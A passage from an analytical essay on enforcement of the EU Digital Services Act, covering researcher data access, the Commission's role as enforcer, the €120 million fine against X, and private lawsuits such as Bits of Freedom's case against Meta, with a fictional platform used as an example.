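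Better preparation will not solve everything. Coimisiún na Meán published guidance for applicants only in February 2026, the month of the rejection. Klinger, Ohme and Seiling (2026) point out in *Open Sesame?* that funding is another obstacle. Applicants must show that they already have money for the project, while funders want to know, before they pay, that the data will be available. Ohme and Seiling work at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, which collects researchers' experiences with both kinds of access.

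Coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, mostly for social media data, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). In June, the law firm Matheson noted in *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* that the Irish regulator had not yet used its power to request data. In mid-September, Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, told a conference that coordinators had approved no applications, according to notes in Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026). More than ten months after the portal opened, the route had produced no data, and nobody knew how platforms would respond to a formal request.

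### Access to public data

The route to public data is quicker, but the platform decides who qualifies. Klinger and colleagues cite figures the companies disclosed under the EU's code on disinformation. TikTok accepted 34% of applications in the second half of 2024 and 76% in the first half of 2025, while YouTube's rate rose from 33% to 61%. The companies did not give common reasons for rejections, so the rise could reflect better applications as well as more generous decisions.

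Researchers who reported to the Weizenbaum Institute's tracker waited an average of 69 days for X, 32 for TikTok and 13 for YouTube, but these averages come from only 17, 13 and three applications respectively. Bruns reports from another talk that X rejected about three quarters of the applications in such tracking, and that some platforms demand information on their forms that Article 40 does not require. Delays can also change the research. One team Bruns describes had to alter its plans to make the data and periods comparable across platforms.

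In October 2025 the Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok and Meta over researchers' access to data. The University of Sydney's *Backlash isn’t failure* (2026) wrongly presents these as established breaches. In May 2026 the Commission named two concluded cases on public data, the fine against X and binding commitments from AliExpress, but not those against TikTok or Meta. The findings against Meta also covered its tools for reporting illegal content, the subject of Euronews' *Meta must make it easier to report illegal content under EU rules* (2026), published on 3 December.

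### Privacy, security and trade secrets

Platforms have defensible reasons to be careful about giving researchers access to data. In the Cambridge Analytica affair, an academic's app collected millions of Facebook users' data, which then went to a political consultancy. Even public posts can reveal a person's religion, politics or sexuality, and Klinger and colleagues admit that researchers have often stored such data carelessly. Exposure logs are even more sensitive because they can show that a particular teenager watched videos about self-harm night after night. Detailed knowledge of moderation systems would help spammers evade them, and competitors could learn from how a recommender system works.

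These arguments justify safeguards more than they justify refusing access. According to Bruns's notes, Weller observed that the platforms that call their data too sensitive for researchers also sell data to customers. Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* reports that X cited data protection as grounds for rejecting researchers from outside the EU. A secure environment can protect both users and trade secrets if someone other than the platform can make sure it works.

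The meaning of "data" is likely to cause further disputes, because neither the DSA nor the delegated act formally defines it. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that companies use this gap to restrict researchers to aggregated, anonymised and predefined datasets. Participants in the Observatory's workshop wanted the definition to include internal policies and records of design decisions. The catalogues that should list the data available to researchers are still sparse. Klinger and colleagues cite the pornography site XNXX's catalogue as a good if incomplete example, and Meta's as a bad one.

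### What outsiders could learn about an algorithm

| Check | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | Whether code and internal documents match the platform's statements; with proper tests, how the system treats different users | Anything on which the auditor gives no opinion, which so far includes the design of recommenders |
| Public-data access | Which posts are online and how widely they spread | Who saw them, why the recommender chose them, or why a post disappeared |
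| Vetted researcher access | What particular groups saw, how the platform enforced its rules, and the results of its own experiments | Anything the platform did not record, or that the regulator did not approve |

The platform's experiments matter because logs alone rarely establish a cause. If Vidlane's logs show that teenagers saw three times as many self-harm clips after the ranking changed, the cause could be the new ranking or a wave of such videos that month. But if Vidlane had first given the new ranking to a random half of its teenage accounts, and exposure rose only in that half, the ranking caused the rise. Platforms run such experiments constantly, and Weller reports that researchers have asked for the results. Outside researchers cannot reproduce these experiments with public data and have no power under Article 40 to order new ones.

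Internal documents could show whether Vidlane's managers knew of the result and launched the ranking anyway. An auditor can demand these documents now, but a researcher may first have to establish that they count as data. Neither logs nor documents fully show how the clips affected viewers. Stravato Emes (2026), in *Why Better Platform Data Won’t Show Regulators What They Need to See*, argues that even a fully cooperative platform could not supply all the evidence the DSA requires. To study the effects on Vidlane's teenagers, researchers would also need to collect interviews, surveys or health data themselves.

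## The Commission as enforcer, from the 2022 design to the fines and court cases

Under the Commission's December 2020 proposal, it would have stepped in against a very large platform only after the regulator in the company's home country had failed to act, asked for help or found a breach. In November 2021 the Council, which represents the member states, put the Commission in charge instead. Van Hoboken assessed this change in two essays before Parliament's final vote, one with Bengi Zeybek in February 2022 and one with Ilaria Buri that June. He thought the reasons for it were sound but doubted that the Commission was independent and well equipped enough for the job.

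### Why the EU chose central enforcement

Under the GDPR, the data protection authority of the country where a company has its main EU establishment leads cross-border cases. For many American technology firms, that country is Ireland. Critics accused the Irish authority of acting slowly and rarely. In *The DSA supervision and enforcement architecture*, Buri and van Hoboken recount how a group of member states led by France called for a central regulator in autumn 2021. These states thought the Commission would stand up to the platforms better than an authority in a country whose economy depends heavily on them. Van Hoboken also compared the GDPR and the DSA in *European Lessons in Self-Experimentation*, an essay for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank.

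In *The Enforcement Aspects of the DSA*, Zeybek and van Hoboken (2022) saw a second advantage in having a single regulator, which could apply the law consistently to all the largest services. But they expected it to need national help with questions such as the limits of free speech, which differ between countries.

Their main concern was overlap with other regulators. Data protection authorities oversee a recommender's processing of personal data, media regulators oversee video services, and consumer authorities oversee online sales. For example, if the Commission wants the fictional platform Vidlane to keep self-harm clips away from minors, Vidlane may collect more data to estimate its users' ages, and a data protection authority may object. Zeybek and van Hoboken criticised the proposal for leaving cooperation between these bodies largely optional, though they recognised that too much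 coordination would slow everyone down. The problem remains. Zenner and Koomen (2026), in *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap*, count 315 bodies with a role in governing, implementing or enforcing digital law at EU level alone, and note that TikTok's recommender has to comply with four EU laws.

In June 2022 Buri and van Hoboken still did not know which Commission department would enforce the DSA or whether it would have enough staff. The task went to DG Connect, the department for digital policy, which had little experience of enforcement. Buri and van Hoboken also objected that only the regulator in a platform's home country could approve vetted researchers, and predicted that requests would pile up, mainly in Ireland. No approvals had been given by mid-September 2026, which supports their prediction of delay but does not show that the Commission would have been faster.

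### The separation-of-powers objection

Van Hoboken and colleagues criticized the Commission's role most sharply in the foreword to the 2023 book *Putting the DSA into Practice*, where they pointed out that the Commission is the EU's executive and "not an independent regulatory authority". It had proposed the DSA, taken an active part in the negotiations and then become its main enforcer. They considered this a constitutional problem that would grow if the EU gave the Commission similar powers under later laws. They called for continued debate but did not propose another enforcer.

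The objection assumes that whoever applies a law to individual cases should have no other stake in the result. The Commission also negotiates trade agreements and needs the support of national governments, so it may have reasons to be lenient or harsh that are unrelated to a platform's conduct. The DSA requires national coordinators, but not the Commission, to act with "complete independence". Zeybek and van Hoboken were also concerned that the Commission chairs the Board, which is supposed to advise it.

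Buri gave examples in her own chapter, *A Regulator Caught Between Conflicting Policy Objectives* (2022). The Commission had twice approved arrangements for sending personal data to the United States that the EU's Court of Justice later struck down for failing to protect Europeans' rights. In May 2022, the Commission proposed making companies scan private messages for child sexual abuse material. Buri asked whether the Commission, which considered such scanning proportionate, would apply the same standard to platforms' mitigation measures under the DSA. These were conflicts in principle, because the Commission had not yet enforced the DSA.

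Defenders of the Commission can reply that only a large institution can take on companies of this size, and that the EU courts review its decisions. The courts are a real check. In September 2025 the General Court annulled the decisions setting Meta's and TikTok's supervisory fees because the Commission had used the wrong kind of legal act to establish how the fees are calculated. The Commission has done better on designations. According to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, Amazon, Zalando and Stripchat have all lost their challenges in the General Court, although Amazon and Zalando have appealed.

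But judicial review protects companies from unfounded decisions better than it protects the public from cases the Commission leaves unfinished. It can also be very slow. In the Google Shopping competition case, the Commission took almost seven years to reach a decision, and Google's appeals took more than seven years after that.

### The fine against X and American pressure

Harfst, Mast and Schulz (2025), in *Independence as a Desideratum*, found early signs of political influence towards both stronger and weaker enforcement. In August 2024 Thierry Breton, then the commissioner responsible for the DSA, publicly warned Elon Musk about "harmful content" before Musk interviewed Donald Trump live on X. Civil society groups told Breton to stop politicising the law. After Trump returned to office, the worry was that the Commission would do too little. The US State Department called the DSA "Orwellian",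 and the US government threatened tariffs and visa bans.

The Commission opened its investigation of X in December 2023 and issued preliminary findings in July 2024. In *Waiting for the DSA's Big Enforcement Moment*, Jóźwiak, a researcher at the DSA Observatory, noted that anonymous sources had expected a fine in the summer of 2025. That summer the EU and the United States instead concluded a trade deal with a vague promise to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". Jóźwiak suggested that central enforcement, meant to be the DSA's greatest strength, was becoming a weakness because it left a single target for political pressure.

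Nine days after her article appeared, on 5 December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. It had three grounds:

- X sold its blue "verified" checkmark without meaningfully checking who the buyer was, which deceived users (Article 25);
- its public archive of advertisements lacked information needed to detect scams and other risks (Article 39);
- it obstructed researchers' access to public data (Article 40(12)).

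On the same day, the Commission accepted binding commitments from TikTok to address shortcomings in its advertising archive, and so closed that case without a fine.

Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, called the fine an attack on the American people. Later that month the State Department barred Breton and four campaigners against online hate and disinformation from entering the United States. X challenged the Commission's decision before the General Court in February 2026.

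The 17 months between the preliminary findings and the fine are consistent with the Commission waiting for the trade talks to end, but do not prove it. X had also changed how it explained the checkmark shortly before that summer, and the Commission had to consider whether this mattered. The stronger evidence comes from a neighbouring law, the Digital Markets Act. Zenner and Koomen report that in early 2026 Commission president Ursula von der Leyen personally directed the delay of a fine over Google Search that officials had already prepared. If the foreword's argument is right, we would expect this kind of interference.

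Van Hoboken was too optimistic in 2022 when he and Buri counted "strict deadlines" for national regulators and the Commission among the new system's strengths. The DSA sets deadlines for many individual steps, but none for the Commission to finish an investigation.

### Whether any decision rests on the risk duties

By late November 2025 the Commission had sent more than 70 requests for information and opened 14 proceedings, according to Jóźwiak: eight against social media, four against pornography sites and two against marketplaces. It had issued preliminary findings in six and closed two cases with commitments. These are some of the main cases up to December 2026:

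| Case | Opened | Step reached | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok Lite, rewards for watching videos | April 2024 | Commitments, August 2024 | 3½ months |
| AliExpress, several duties | March 2024 | Commitments on part of the case, June 2025 | 15 months |
| X, checkmark, advertising and data | December 2023 | €120 million fine, December 2025 | 24 months |
| TikTok, addictive design | February 2024 | Preliminary findings, February 2026 | 24 months |
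| Meta, addictive design | May 2024 | Preliminary findings, July 2026 | 26 months |
| Meta, reporting of illegal content and complaints | April 2024 | Commitments, December 2026 | 31 months |
| Meta, scam advertisements | April 2024 | Preliminary findings, December 2026 | 31 months |

The Commission fined X on three charges that Jóźwiak had described as relatively simple. It left open the part of the case about X's risk assessment and mitigation under Articles 34 and 35.

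The TikTok Lite case did concern the risk duties. TikTok had launched an app in France and Spain that gave users vouchers for watching videos, without first sending the Commission a risk assessment. TikTok then withdrew the rewards from the EU and promised not to bring them back, and the Commission made the promise binding. The case ended quickly, and the outcome probably spared many teenagers an incentive to keep scrolling. But because commitments close a case without a finding of breach, the Commission did not have to explain what a proper assessment would have contained.

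The most detailed use of Articles 34 and 35 against Meta dates from 3 December 2026. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes millions of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram that users saw billions of times. Many used AI-generated or manipulated images of public figures to promote fake investments. The European Commission provisionally found that Meta had not properly assessed such tactics, had done too little against fake accounts that post these advertisements in bulk, and had not given users adequate tools to report the advertisements.

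Part of the evidence comes from Meta's own first four yearly assessments. The risk appeared in all of them and remained largely unchanged, so the Commission concluded that Meta had failed to learn from experience. Vague assessments can thus become useful to a regulator once it has several to compare.

None of the cases in the table has required the Commission to settle how much lawful but harmful speech a platform should tolerate. This bears on van Hoboken's objection, because critics consider an executive least suited to that kind of judgment. The Commission's first preliminary findings on risk, against AliExpress and Temu in 2025, concerned consumer protection, which other EU laws define in detail. Those against TikTok and Meta in 2026 concern addictive design and fraud. The critics' concern about legitimacy is therefore still largely untested, while events have given more support to their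 concern about trade and foreign policy.

### Proposals to separate enforcement from politics

Harfst, Mast and Schulz describe three alternatives. The EU could leave the enforcement team inside the Commission but protect it from instructions, as it does with Eurostat, the statistical office. This would preserve the team's experience, though the Commission would still control its budget and appointments. The EU could also set up a specialised agency. The third option, a new body modelled on institutions such as the European Central Bank, would allow the most independence but require the most legislation.

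The *Meroni* doctrine, named after a 1958 judgment of the Court of Justice, allows EU institutions to delegate clearly defined executive powers to agencies, but not wide discretion over policy. A 2014 judgment relaxed this for powers that the law precisely limits. Enforcement of the risk duties is hard to delegate to an agency under this doctrine, because judging whether a measure is "reasonable, proportionate and effective" involves a great deal of discretion.

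Zenner and Koomen propose to proceed in stages. Regulators would first coordinate their work through a forum, which would also address the overlaps that Zeybek and van Hoboken criticised. The EU would then turn the European Health and Digital Executive Agency into an enforcement agency with its own powers during the 2028–2034 budget period, and leave treaty changes for later. Starting from an existing agency would save time and money, but it would not remove the legal difficulty, and the Commission has resisted giving up such powers before.

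In December 2026 the Commission opened a call for evidence for its evaluation of the DSA, which the law requires by November 2027. The Commission will therefore assess how well a law that it proposed and enforces is working.

### Private enforcement

In June 2025, van Hoboken, Paddy Leerssen, Anna van Duin and Iris Toepoel published *Pathways to Private Enforcement of the Digital Services Act*, a report on how users and organisations can take platforms to court themselves, without depending on the Commission. The report examines which of the law's duties have "direct effect", meaning that they are clear and unconditional enough for a claimant to rely on them before a national court. If a duty lacks direct effect, a claimant may still be able to use it indirectly, as evidence that the platform broke a contract or committed a tort (a civil wrong) under national law.

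| Provision | Possible claim | Prospects, according to Leerssen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14, terms and conditions | A user challenges the removal of a post | Among the clearest grounds for a direct claim |
| Article 25, deceptive design | A user or organisation demands a change to the interface | Strong, but claimants must show they are entitled to sue, and other laws overlap |
| Article 40(12), public data | A researcher demands access | Strong, but the procedural conditions are unclear |
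| Article 35, mitigation of systemic risks | A user demands better protection | Weaker as a direct claim; more promising through national law or after a regulator's decision |

Individual users and organisations that represent them can sue. Depending on the claim and national procedure, a court can award damages or order the platform to change its conduct. Van Hoboken, Leerssen and van Duin developed the analysis of Articles 14, 25 and 35 in *Private Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2026), an article in the *European Review of Private Law* that connects it to wider debates about tort and contract.

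Bits of Freedom, on whose board van Hoboken once sat, brought a case against Meta that shows how quickly a court can act. Facebook and Instagram users had trouble finding the feed without profiling, and the apps did not save their choice of it. Bits of Freedom asked the Amsterdam District Court for a preliminary order. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary, the court held on 2 October 2025 that Meta had breached Article 27, which requires platforms that offer several versions of a recommender to make the choice between them easily accessible.

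The court gave Meta two weeks to make the option easy to reach and to remember the user's choice, partly because the Netherlands would vote on 29 October. Meta would owe €100,000 for each day of delay, up to €5 million. Meta said it had already made substantial changes to meet its obligations, according to an AFP report on SpaceDaily. It also appealed. The DSA Observatory's *Ineffective by design* (2026) notes that Meta changed its interface for Dutch users in January 2026, well after the election.

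On 10 March 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the order and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. The court considered the original limit "an insufficient incentive for compliance", according to EDRi's *Court again rules in favour of Bits of Freedom*. Bits of Freedom then spent months checking whether Meta complied with the order. In August, its *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) told users that the choice was now theirs.

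The order required the change only in the Netherlands. Brandstätter (2026), in *Big Tech is seeing lawsuits stack up over EU digital rules*, warns that national cases could produce inconsistent obligations across countries, which central enforcement was supposed to prevent. The EU courts could clarify whether private claimants can enforce the DSA alongside regulators, but Peers observed in October 2026 that they had not yet done so.

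Claims about systemic risk are much harder to win than the Bits of Freedom claim, because a judge can see whether an app remembers a setting. Suppose the parents of a 15-year-old girl sue Vidlane because its new ranking showed her self-harm clips night after night. Article 35 protects the public at large and lets Vidlane choose among many measures, so it is hard to tell from it what the company owed their daughter. The parents would do better to argue negligence under national law and use Article 35 to show what a careful platform would have done.

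The parents would have a stronger case if the Commission had already found a breach, because national courts may not contradict its decisions under the DSA. Leerssen and colleagues consider such follow-on claims for damages an important option for enforcing the risk duties. Commitments like TikTok's help claimants less because they contain no finding of breach. Even with a Commission decision, the parents would still have to prove that the clips harmed their daughter, and Vidlane holds the records of what she saw.
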